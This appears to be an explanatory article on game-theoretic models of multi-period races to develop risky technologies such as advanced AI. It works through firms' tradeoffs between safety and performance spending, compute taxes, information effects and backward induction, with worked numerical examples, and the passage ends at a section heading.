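# Multi-period races to develop a risky technology

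## What is the one-period race between safety and performance?

A multi-period race to develop a risky technology is a model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In each period, rival companies or states choose how much to spend on getting ahead and how much on preventing an accident that would hurt all of them. In most recent work the technology is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), though little in the equations is specific to it. Economists developed much of the mathematics earlier, to study firms racing for a patent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on patent-race models going back to 1979. In an ordinary patent race, a firm can at worst lose and waste its research money. The newer models add a disaster that ends or reduces every firm's payoffs, including the winner's.

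The simplest version has a single period. All firms choose simultaneously and only once, then chance determines the winner and the game ends.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a blog post on modelling AI governance, has a small example with two invented companies, ShallowMind and ClosedAI. Each can act safely and earn 1. Or it can take a risk that triples its own payoff but brings a one-in-two chance of a disaster, which leaves both companies with nothing. The two risks are independent. Here are the expected payoffs, ShallowMind's first:

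| | ClosedAI safe | ClosedAI risky |
|---|---|---|
| ShallowMind safe | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| ShallowMind risky | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

If ClosedAI acts safely, ShallowMind earns 1 by acting safely and 1.5 by taking the risk. If ClosedAI takes the risk, ShallowMind earns 0.5 by acting safely and 0.75 by taking the risk. ShallowMind does better by taking the risk in both cases, and the same is true for ClosedAI, so both take it and earn 0.75 each. They would have earned 1 each if both had acted safely. The two risky choices form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. This particular game is a prisoner's dilemma because its only equilibrium is worse for both players than another possible outcome.

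An equilibrium isn't necessarily bad, and a game can have more than one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would both rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one they will pick.

### From two choices to a spending decision

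Real developers choose amounts. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each of $n$ firms buys some quantity of an input at a price $r$ per unit and divides it between performance and safety. The input they have in mind is compute, meaning computing power. Firm $i$ puts $X_{p,i}$ units into performance and $X_{s,i}$ into safety, and gets

$$p_i = B X_{p,i}^{\beta}, \qquad s_i = A X_{s,i}^{\alpha}\, p_i^{-\theta}.$$

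$A$ and $B$ measure how productive the firm is at each task. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well each task scales with compute. At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a firm needs four times the compute to double its performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because the measured performance of neural networks rises with compute roughly as a power law. They had much less evidence about how safety scales.

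The remaining parameter, $\theta$, sets the tradeoff between safety and performance. When $\theta$ is positive, a stronger system is harder to make safe, so the same safety effort produces less safety. When it is zero, performance does not affect how hard the system is to make safe. It could be negative in a market where only safe products perform well. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but unreliable. Firms have no fixed budget, so they can always get more of both safety and performance by spending more.

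The number $s_i$ is the odds that firm $i$ does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4 mean four chances of safety to one of disaster, so the probability of safety is $s_i/(1+s_i)$, or 80 percent. In the base case any firm can cause the disaster, whether it wins or loses, and the risks are independent. The chance that nobody causes one is therefore the product

$$\sigma = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{s_j}{1+s_j}.$$

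Next the model needs a rule for who wins. A contest success function, as Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, defines it, gives each player's probability of winning as a function of all the players' efforts. Jensen and colleagues use the plainest one, in which a firm's chance equals its share of total performance:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

A firm with twice its only rival's performance wins two times in three. Other formulas reward the same lead more heavily. For example, if the formula first cubes each performance level, the better firm wins eight times in nine. How heavily a formula rewards a lead is called the decisiveness of the contest, and it matters a good deal. The formula above uses the ratio of performance levels, but Skaperdas also considers a second family of formulas that use the difference. Under a difference formula, a ten-point lead is worth the same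 at any level of performance.

The prize is winner-takes-all: the winner receives 1, the others nothing. If there is a disaster nobody receives anything, and firm $i$ pays a cost $d_i$ on top. Its expected payoff, after paying for compute, is

$$u_i = q_i\,\sigma - d_i\,(1-\sigma) - r\,(X_{p,i} + X_{s,i}).$$

Two things in this expression lead firms to choose differently than they would if they decided together. Safety is a public good, so when one firm lowers the chance of disaster, every other firm benefits just as much without contributing, and each has a reason to rely on the others' efforts. The prize for performance is fixed, so when one firm raises its own chance of winning, its rivals' chances fall by the same total. Gan separates the same two forces, the contest for the prize and what he calls the hazard externality, meaning that a developer bears only part of the danger its speed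 adds.

### One case, solved by hand

Jensen and colleagues found no general formula for the equilibrium and computed it numerically, having each firm choose its best response to the others' last choices until no firm wanted to change. The equilibrium can be worked out by hand in simple cases, such as two identical firms with $A = B = \alpha = \beta = 1$, no tradeoff ($\theta = 0$), no disaster cost beyond the lost prize ($d = 0$), and an input price of 0.01. Performance and safety then equal the units of compute put into each.

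At its best choice a firm gains exactly as much from one more unit as the unit costs. For performance, when the firms are level, one more unit raises the chance of winning by $1/(4p)$, and the prize survives with probability $\sigma$. For safety, one more unit raises the firm's own no-disaster chance by $1/(1+s)^2$. That helps only if the rival causes no disaster either, and the firm expects only half the prize. The two conditions are

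$$\frac{\sigma}{4p} = 0.01, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s}{1+s}\cdot\frac{1}{(1+s)^2} = 0.01.$$

The second condition can be solved without the first and gives $s \approx 5.5$. It has another solution near 0.02, but there each firm would lose money and would rather spend nothing. At $s \approx 5.5$, each firm is safe with probability 0.846 and both are safe with probability 0.716, so the chance of disaster is about 28 percent. Performance is $0.716/0.04 \approx 17.9$, so each firm spends more than three times as much on winning as on safety. Each firm's expected payoff is about 0.12.

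If the two firms chose together to maximise the sum of their payoffs, they would both cut performance to the same token level, since their chances are even whether each spends 17.9 or almost nothing. They would also count the whole prize when deciding on safety, which changes the right-hand side of the condition on $s/(1+s)^3$ from 0.02 to 0.01. Safety would rise to about 8.5, the chance of disaster would fall to about 20 percent, and each firm's payoff would rise to about 0.32.

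About 0.18 of that 0.19 gain is saved performance spending. The extra safety is worth only about 0.01 to each firm. So in this example the firms have a strong profit motive to end the performance contest but a fairly weak one to fix the safety problem, even though safety is what an outsider would care about.

Adding a disaster cost lowers the chance of disaster but does not remove the free-riding. When $d = 1$, a disaster costs each firm an additional amount equal to the prize. The equilibrium chance of disaster then drops to about 16 percent, while the joint choice would lower it to about 12 percent. With $n$ identical firms, each firm's private stake in avoiding disaster is $1/n + d$, which is one $n$th of their combined stake, $1 + nd$, for any value of $d$.

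Setting $B = 2$ makes both firms twice as good at producing performance. Both then produce twice as much performance, and their chances of winning stay at one half. Safety also stays the same, because a firm that shifted money into safety would lower its own chance of winning while sharing the benefit with its rival.

### When does expensive compute make the race safer?

A government or large supplier might try to slow a dangerous race by raising the price of compute. Whether this helps depends on how safety and performance scale. For identical firms, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher input price raises the chance of a safe outcome if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$.

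To see where the threshold comes from, substitute the performance formula into the safety formula:

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\, X_s^{\alpha} X_p^{-\theta\beta}.$$

If a firm multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by a factor $c$, its safety changes by a factor of $c^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. When $\alpha$ exceeds $\theta\beta$, a firm that scales up both becomes safer, so expensive compute, which reduces both, makes it more dangerous. When $\theta\beta$ is larger, expensive compute makes the firm safer, because scaling up adds more danger through performance than the extra safety spending can offset.

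The solved case, with $\theta = 0$ and $\alpha/\beta = 1$, falls on the side of the threshold where a tax increases the risk. Doubling the input price to 0.02 raises the chance of disaster from 28 percent to about 40 percent. With $\theta = 2$ and everything else unchanged, the same doubling lowers it slightly, from 40.2 to 38.9 percent. Nobody has good measurements of these exponents for AI systems, and one would need them to know whether taxing compute would improve safety. Jensen and colleagues checked the threshold result by computer over many parameter values, but they say this is not a proof.

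### Who can cause the disaster?

So far the losing firm has been as dangerous as the winner. Jensen and colleagues also solve a version in which only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, as might be true if the loser's system never gets built or used. In the two-firm example with $d = 0$, safety rises a little, from 5.5 to about 6.1, and the chance of disaster halves, from 28 to 14 percent. The chance falls mostly because there is one source of danger instead of two, and only a little because the firms behave more safely.

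However, the incentive to free-ride disappears. The winner's safety now protects a prize that belongs entirely to the winner, and with $d = 0$ the loser has nothing at stake. The firms therefore choose exactly the level of safety they would have chosen together. Free-riding returns if the loser also has something to lose in a disaster.

Some policy conclusions depend on the same assumption. Suppose one firm believes that safety is expensive and its rival believes it is nearly free. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the beliefs are far enough apart, subsidizing the more worried firm is better for safety than giving the same subsidy to its rival. Jensen and colleagues find that this does not hold in general when every firm can cause a disaster. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, the next post in the same blog series, offers a reason for a related puzzle, in which the worried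 firm is the one with the higher disaster cost: a competitor at a price disadvantage often takes more risks to keep up instead of giving up, and it can cause a disaster even if it loses. Only a very large subsidy avoids this problem. When $d$ is positive, making compute cheap enough for a single firm practically takes its rivals out of the race, and that firm can then turn its resources to safety.

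### Racing to the precipice

The assumption that only the winner matters comes from an older model, which most later work takes as its starting point. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine $n$ teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability $s$ and ends in disaster with probability $1 - s$. The only disadvantage of safety in this model is that it lowers a team's score.

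A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team succeeds, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The range $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When $\mu$ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by cutting corners.

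Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under different assumptions about what the teams know. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. All choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team shaves a small amount $\varepsilon$ off its safety, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning rather than watching a rival win is worth $se$. Against this it runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

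$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams, more enmity and a smaller role for capability all make the race more dangerous, and the formula shows each effect at a glance.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the only difference in capability that matters is the gap $\Delta$ between the top two. The leader sets $s = \Delta/e$, which is just low enough that the runner-up has no reason to undercut it, so the leader takes almost no precautions when the gap is small.

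Working out their formulas for full enmity ($e = 1$) and $\mu = 2$ gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Their own capability only | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Comparing the rows shows that, surprisingly, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference between the two lower rows by looking at when the winner takes risks. With private knowledge, a winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as $\mu$ grows. With public knowledge, two strong teams also race recklessly if their capabilities happen to be close, which occurs much more often than all the teams being weak.

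Both findings have exceptions. When enmity and $\mu$ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the chance of disaster is 67 percent under public knowledge and 78 percent under private knowledge. And when teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be weak. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 percent to 1.3 percent.

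The result about information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however thin the margin. Decisiveness is therefore at its maximum, and a team that learns of a close rival can gain from even a tiny cut in safety. In the later model of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, revealing capabilities can intensify competition if rivals learn that they are close, or reduce it if they learn that they are far apart.

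In this 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit. Two states each choose either to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or to pause and be safe, and the harm $C$ from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. A difference-form contest success function determines each state's chance of winning. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and their lower value for technological uncertainty (0.1), their formulas make a mutual pause an equilibrium once $C$ is about 1.6 times the prize. A mutual race remains an equilibrium until $C$ exceeds about 8.9 times the prize. Between those values both are equilibria, as with the two coffee shops, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which it has no way to find out because they choose only once and at the same time.

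### What one period leaves out

Jensen and colleagues end by calling for a version with several periods, and Roussel and colleagues list the single period first among the simplifications they would relax. Part of the reason is that a firm's lead depends on its earlier choices. The one-period models take each firm's productivity or capability as given, so a firm can't fall behind because it spent last year on safety, or catch up because it didn't.

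A firm in the one-period race also cannot wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. They find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A one-period game cannot represent this behavior because it has no later date at which the laggard could catch up.

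A one-period race also leaves out firms' responses to each other, because a firm that moves once cannot punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for slowing down. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which every team lowers its precautions slightly, sees the others do the same, and lowers them again, but their equations give only the end point. When firms can respond, a Nash equilibrium may depend on threats that no firm would carry out, so theorists use stricter versions of it, subgame-perfect and Markov perfect equilibrium.

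A one-period model also has to treat the loss of future profits as a fixed cost, $d$. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose their speed of development at every date, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. How much a firm loses then depends on how the race would have continued. Ten more years of ruinous racing are worth less than ten years of calm, shared profits, so a firm that expects the race to stay fierce has less to lose and less reason to be careful today.

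## What changes when the race lasts several periods?

A model of a race with several periods has to track the state, which is game theorists' term for everything about the past that matters for the rest of the game. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the state consists of three numbers: the capability of each of the two firms, and a safety threshold, which is the highest capability that brings no risk of disaster given the safety work done so far. Two races with the same three numbers have the same prospects, even if different firms were ahead five years ago.

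### From a payoff to a value

The model also needs a transition rule, which determines next period's state from this period's state and choices. The rule can include luck: in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each country's technical knowledge grows partly at random, so a laggard can catch up or even overtake the leader. Firms usually care less about later payoffs, and a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measures how much less. At $\delta = 0.9$, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today. The horizon, or number of periods, can be fixed or infinite, or it can depend on chance if the race ends when somebody wins.

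Let $z$ be the current state, $z'$ next period's state, and $x$ the spending choices of all firms, of which $x_i$ is firm $i$'s own. The value of the game to firm $i$ is then

$$V_i(z) = \max_{x_i}\Big\{\sigma(z,x)\,\big[\pi_i(z,x) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\,V_i(z')\big] - \big(1-\sigma(z,x)\big)\,d_i - c_i(x_i)\Big\}.$$

As before, $\sigma$ is the chance that no disaster happens this period and $d_i$ is what a disaster costs the firm. The firm's expected prize or profit this period is $\pi_i$, and its spending is $c_i$. The new term, $\mathbb{E}\,V_i(z')$, is the continuation value, which is what the firm expects to earn from the next period onward if no disaster happens now. It is zero if somebody wins this period and the race is over. Setting $\delta = 0$ and $\pi_i = q_i$ gives back the one-period payoff.

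Economists call this a Bellman equation. The unknown function $V_i$ appears on both sides because today's value depends on tomorrow's. If the race has a last period, one can solve that period first and work backward. Otherwise, one looks for a function that satisfies the equation in every state at once.

Many recent models shrink the periods until firms choose at every instant. The chance of disaster then becomes a hazard rate $\lambda$, the chance per unit of time given that no disaster has happened yet. Hazards add up over time. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and makes the chance of disaster $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. With a discount rate $\rho$ in place of the discount factor, the Bellman equation becomes

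$$(\rho + \lambda)\,V_i = \pi_i - c_i - \lambda d_i + \dot V_i,$$

where $\dot V_i$ is the rate at which the firm's value changes as the state moves. The hazard rate stands right beside the discount rate, so danger that a firm cannot influence makes the firm act as if it were less patient. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a steady profit of 1 a year is worth 20. A constant hazard of 10 percent a year lowers that to about 6.7.

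The one-period model of Jensen and colleagues has a multi-period version, though only in code. The blog series that begins with *An economic model for AI governance* sets out the one-period theory. In *ai dynamic game*, a code repository by the same author, each player chooses a whole schedule of safety and performance spending. The old rule for winning no longer works here. If each firm's chance equals its share of total performance, the chances add up to 1 and somebody always wins in the first period. One rule in the repository instead gives firm $i$ a chance of

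$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{1 + \sum_j p_j}$$

in each period. If two firms each have a performance of 1, each wins with probability one third and the race goes on with probability one third. The chance that it has ended by the second period is eight in nine. (The repository's documentation gives the formula for this number but labels it the chance that the race ends exactly in period $t$, which for the second period would be two in nine.) Under this rule, performance spending also shortens the race, which it cannot do when there is only one period. The documentation explains how to set up such games but doesn't report what their equilibria look like.

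### How does today's choice change later payoffs?

Performance carries over from one period to the next. Suppose two firms start with a performance of 10 each, and one of them wins a prize at the end of the second period. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total performance. In the first period, one firm adds 10 while the other spends the same amount of money on safety. In the second period, both add 10. The firm that skipped safety now has 30 against 20 and wins with probability 60 percent. If the contest is more decisive, with chances based on the cubes of the performance levels, that probability rises to 77 percent. To even the odds, the careful firm would have to add 20 in the second period instead of 10.

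An early advantage can also compound. In Gan's scenario, the race starts with a system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Because AI systems help with AI research, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. At full speed, the race takes 18 months, and the first half of the progress takes about 15 months.

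Safety knowledge also accumulates, so safety effort protects future systems as well as the one a firm is building now, unlike in the one-period race. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock $S$ that multiplies the hazard rate at every later level of capability by $e^{-S}$. A year of safety research at his baseline rate adds about 1.03 to the stock, which cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A lab can therefore become safer by arriving later. If it halves the share of its compute that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, it arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the lab's total compute keeps growing. On arrival, the stock multiplies the hazard by about 0.15 instead of 0.21. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the learning rate. Gan chose it to match risk judgments by the AI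 Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In Gan's race and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a rate firms do not control, and each firm chooses only how fast to advance its capability. A firm can therefore get more safety only by waiting, whereas firms in Jensen and colleagues' model could buy it.

Survival carries over as well, since a disaster ends the firm's later profits. Take a firm that earns 1 each period, with $\delta = 0.9$. This period it can take a shortcut that raises its profit to 2 but carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster that ends everything. If there were only one period, it would take the shortcut, since the expected profit of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ is more than 1. Suppose instead that the game goes on forever and that the later periods are safe. Those later periods are worth 10 to the firm when the next period starts, which is 9 after discounting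 to today. The firm then rejects the shortcut, because acting safely gives $1 + 9 = 10$ and the shortcut gives $0.9 \times (2 + 9) = 9.9$.

Now suppose that rivals will race in every later period, whatever this firm does, with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each time. The value of the game from next period onward drops from 10 to about 4.7, or 4.3 after discounting. Acting safely today gives about 5.3 and the shortcut about 5.6, so the firm takes the shortcut. The shortcut itself hasn't changed, but the firm takes it because it has less future value to lose. The rivals may reason the same way about this firm.

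Rivals can also respond to what a firm does. In the earlier example, ShallowMind and ClosedAI each earn 1 if both are safe and 0.75 if both take risks, while a company that takes a risk alone earns 1.5. Suppose they play this game every period and see each other's choices, and a disaster wipes out only that period's payoffs. Each company acts safely until one of them takes a risk, after which both take risks forever. With $\delta = 0.9$, staying safe is worth 10 to each. Taking a risk brings 1.5 once and 0.75 in every later period, which is worth 8.25 in total. Both companies therefore stay safe, and the same is true for any $\delta$ of at least two thirds.

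A firm can sometimes end a race without threatening to punish its rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each develop at full speed until they stop for good. Once the risk is high enough compared with the profit from further development, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If firms also see each other's choices immediately, either one can then end the race by stopping first, because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

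### Plans, threats and Markov strategies

A firm can fix its spending schedule for the whole race at the start, which economists call an open-loop strategy, or follow a rule that sets spending each period based on the state of the race, which they call a feedback strategy. The schedules in *ai dynamic game* are open-loop, and so are the research shares in Gan's race, which each lab sets once for the whole race. Such a lab does not speed up if it falls behind in the third month, or pause if its rival pauses. Open-loop plans make the mathematics much easier, but they leave out how rivals respond to each other during the race.

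A Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. Suppose a laggard decides whether to enter a race. If it stays out, the leader earns 1 and the laggard earns nothing. If it enters, the leader can either share the market, which gives each 0.5, or develop so recklessly that each expects to lose 1. The leader threatens to be reckless, and the laggard stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium because the laggard would lose by entering and the leader never has to carry out the threat. But if the laggard did enter, the leader would do better to share. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats, because the strategies must remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories they would never produce. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium here is that the laggard enters and the leader shares.

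A subgame-perfect strategy may still depend on anything that ever happened. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state, and a Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a model of a contest in which progress is partly random, the part of the state that matters is a single number, the gap between the two contestants. A Markov strategy there specifies how far behind a contestant must fall before it drops out, and at which gaps it chooses the risky move over the safe one. (Risky here means that progress is less predictable. There is no disaster.)

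Restricting players to Markov strategies can rule out cooperation. In the repeated game between ShallowMind and ClosedAI, nothing carries over from one period to the next, so the state never changes and a Markov strategy must prescribe the same choice every time. The only Markov perfect equilibrium is for both to take risks in every period. Mutual safety, backed by the threat to take risks forever, is subgame-perfect but not Markov perfect.

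In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) criticize a 2011 arms-race model by the political scientist James Fearon for focusing on Markov perfect equilibrium. They accept that this focus can show what shapes each side's incentives, but it leaves out agreements that the parties enforce themselves by threatening to punish cheating. They consider such agreements essential in past arms competitions. They also find ordinary repeated games inadequate, because those leave out stocks of arms or knowledge that grow over time. Their own model includes both growing stocks of knowledge and rivals who can punish each other.

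The objection has less force when cheating changes the state. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly ends up with more capability, and its rival can react to that capability without remembering the understanding. Slow development can therefore be a Markov perfect equilibrium in that model if the risk is high enough. The paper also proves that a firm whose rival uses a Markov strategy has a Markov best response, so it gains nothing by also tracking past play.

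In continuous time, unlike in a model with separate periods, the firms' strategies may not determine what happens. Suppose two firms start below the safety threshold. They race whenever their capability is above or below it, and slow to the threshold's own speed when they are exactly on it. Once they reach it, they might follow it forever. They might also race straight past it, since they would be on it for only an instant, and slowing down for an instant changes nothing. Both paths fit the strategies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds rules about which paths are possible, and assumes that each firm judges a pair of strategies by the possible path that is best for itself.

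### Does the danger end when development stops?

In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes only from advancing the technology. Fudenberg and Koh compare this to an unknown threshold. Disaster happens when the leading firm's technology crosses the threshold, so a level that was safe to reach is safe to stay at. Once both firms stop advancing, the risk is gone and they keep their current profits forever.

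This assumption gives a stopping rule for a firm whose rival has already stopped. The firm should continue as long as the percentage growth in profit from further development exceeds the hazard rate. For example, if profit would grow by 8 percent a year, the firm continues when the hazard is 5 percent a year and stops when it reaches 10 percent. The discount rate doesn't affect the comparison, because the firm would keep the higher profit forever and a disaster would destroy the same stream of profits.

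A pause carries no risk in *Racing to Ruin*, but it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the danger persists for as long as the leading firm's capability is above the safety threshold, even if nobody is developing anything. A pause reduces the danger only as safety catches up. Suppose the leader is 2 units above the threshold, safety advances by half a unit a year, and each unit of distance adds 5 percentage points to the yearly hazard. If both firms pause, safety catches up in four years, and the hazard falls steadily from 10 percent to zero. The chance of disaster over those four years is about 18 percent. If they keep racing and the leader's capability advances by one unit a year, the distance grows to 4 units over the same period. The chance of disaster is then about 45 percent, and the hazard is still rising when the four years end.

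Gan includes both kinds of danger. He calls the danger of having a system of a given capability in use state hazard, and the danger of training a stronger one, whose properties nobody knows yet, step hazard. If $F$ is the capability of the leading system and $\dot F$ the speed at which it rises, the hazard rate is

$$\lambda = \big[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-S}.$$

State hazard, $h$, builds up with every month, and step hazard, $k$, with every unit of capability gained. In the baseline, each contributes half of the danger at full speed.

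Under this formula, slowing down can reduce total risk only if people use the extra time to learn about safety. If they learned nothing, $S$ would stay constant. The total step hazard would then be the same at any speed, because the labs have to cover the same distance in capability. The total state hazard would be higher at a slower speed, because the race would take longer.

Slower development can raise the total risk even when safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. Gan shows that this happens if all the danger is state hazard and the hazard is the same at every level of capability. The result depends on his assumption that the danger ends with the race, for example because a superhuman system that is still under control can help to make its successors safe. Each month of delay then adds a month of exposure before the danger ends. If the same danger continued after the race, a month of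 delay would add nothing to the total, since people would have been exposed during that month anyway.

### What did these models inherit from patent races?

In the early patent-race models of Loury (1979) and of Lee and Wilde (1980), each firm chooses its research effort only once. The effort determines its chance per year of making the discovery, and whoever discovers first gets the patent. Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start, whereas Lee and Wilde's pay a running cost until somebody wins. If a Lee and Wilde firm spends $c$ a year for a chance $h$ of discovery, its rivals' combined chance is $a$, and the patent is worth $W$, the firm's value is

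$$V = \frac{hW - c}{\rho + h + a}.$$

How firms pay affects how they react to competition. When another rival joins the race, each firm in Loury's model invests less because its money is more likely to be wasted. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm invests more because the new rival raises $a$ and so lowers $V$, the value of still being in the race, which makes winning now more attractive relative to waiting.

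Reinganum (1982) allowed effort to vary over time, but her firms commit to their schedules at the start. Fudenberg et al. (1983) introduced firms that watch each other, and Fudenberg and Koh credit them with the first patent races with several stages. In the 1983 paper, even a small lead can drive a rival out of the race, unless the rival has a chance to leapfrog the leader. Harris and Vickers studied races to a finishing line, with predictable progress in 1985 and uncertain progress in 1987. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) added an intermediate discovery to a two-firm race and worked out how each firm changes its effort when one of them reaches it first. The idea that a firm that falls behind may become discouraged and slow down comes from these models.

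None of these patent models has a shared disaster, though a constant disaster hazard $\eta$ would be easy to add to Lee and Wilde's formula. It would be added to $\rho$, $h$ and $a$ in the denominator, and any cost of the disaster would be subtracted from the numerator. For a single firm, such a hazard would be much like one more rival who might end the race at any moment. This hazard would not depend on the firms' own choices, whereas in the newer models $\eta$ rises when firms speed up or neglect safety, so each firm's choice changes the danger for all the others.

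When the danger is shared, competitors have a second reason for preemption, or moving before a rival does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country may deploy a risky technology early to win, but also to end the race before a less careful rival deploys something worse.

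## How is a two-period race solved?

Game theorists solve a race with a known last period by backward induction. They work out what the players will do in the last period, then use the resulting payoffs to work out what the players will do in the period before. Battigalli's (2025) lecture slides, *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, show the method with two firms, Ann's and Bob's, that choose their output in turn. Ann chooses first. If she produces a lot, Bob earns 1 by producing little and nothing by producing a lot. If she produces little, Bob earns 2 by producing little and 3 by producing a lot. Bob will therefore do the opposite of whatever Ann does. Ann can foresee this, so she produces a lot, which earns her 3, rather than little, which would earn her 1.

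A race between developers is a bit more complicated. The firms choose at the same time, so the last period is a small game with its own Nash equilibrium rather than one firm's decision. A disaster may also happen by chance between periods. Lecture notes from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, cover both extensions and confirm that backward induction still works when the players can see the outcome of the chance event.

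### One period of the race

The following race is an illustrative example, related to the model of Jensen and colleagues but simpler. Its numbers don't describe any real developer.

Two firms each have a budget of 1 per period. Firm $i$ puts $x_i$ into performance and the remaining $1 - x_i$ into safety. Let $X = x_1 + x_2$ be their total performance. The period passes without a disaster with probability $e^{-hX}$, where $h$ measures how dangerous each unit of performance is. If there is no disaster, the firms share a prize of 1 in proportion to their performance (or equally, if neither has any) and play again, each with a discounted continuation value of $\delta V$. A disaster ends the race and costs each firm $d$. Firm $i$'s expected payoff is

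$$u_i = e^{-hX}\left(\frac{x_i}{X} + \delta V\right) - \left(1 - e^{-hX}\right)d.$$

Collecting the terms that depend on survival gives

$$u_i = e^{-hX}\left(\frac{x_i}{X} + d + \delta V\right) - d.$$

The $-d$ at the end is the same whatever the firm does, so it has no effect on the firm's choice.

Now suppose the firms are level and one of them considers a little more performance. Each extra unit raises its share of the prize at a rate of $1/(2X)$. It also raises the danger, at a rate of $h$, to everything the firm has riding on survival: half the prize, the disaster cost it would avoid, and the discounted future. At the firm's best choice these balance:

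$$\frac{1}{2X} = h\left(\frac{1}{2} + d + \delta V\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad X = \frac{1}{2h\left(\frac{1}{2} + d + \delta V\right)}.$$

This holds as long as neither firm runs out of budget. Whatever its rival chooses, a firm's payoff has a single peak, and both firms can be at their peaks only if they spend the same amount. So each period has exactly one equilibrium.

### Working backward

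In this example, $h = 1$ and there is no discounting ($\delta = 1$) and no disaster cost ($d = 0$). In the last period there is no future to protect, so $V = 0$ and total performance is 1. Each firm puts half its budget into performance and half into safety. The chance of disaster is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63 percent, and each firm expects to earn $0.368 \times 0.5 = 0.184$.

That 0.184 is $V$ for the first period. Putting it into the formula gives $X = 1/(2 \times 0.684) = 0.73$, so each firm now spends about 37 percent of its budget on performance and 63 percent on safety. The chance of disaster falls to 52 percent. Each firm expects to earn $0.481 \times 0.684 = 0.329$ from the whole race.

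Both periods are free of disaster with probability $0.481 \times 0.368 = 0.177$, so the chance of disaster over the two periods is 82 percent.

Looking ahead makes the firms only a little more careful. If they ignored the last period until they reached it, they would choose $X = 1$ both times, and the total chance of disaster would be 86 percent. Looking ahead has little effect because the last period is so dangerous that the firms expect to gain little from reaching it. If they knew that it would be completely safe and that they would split its prize, $V$ would be 0.5 instead of 0.184, and the first-period risk would drop to 39 percent.

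If both firms could agree to spend nothing on performance, they would split both prizes without any risk and earn 1 each, three times what they earn by racing. However, neither can credibly promise this. Each would rather compete in the last period, whatever happened in the first, and because the last period has only one equilibrium, neither can use it to reward or punish the other for its earlier behavior.

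### The future works like a disaster cost

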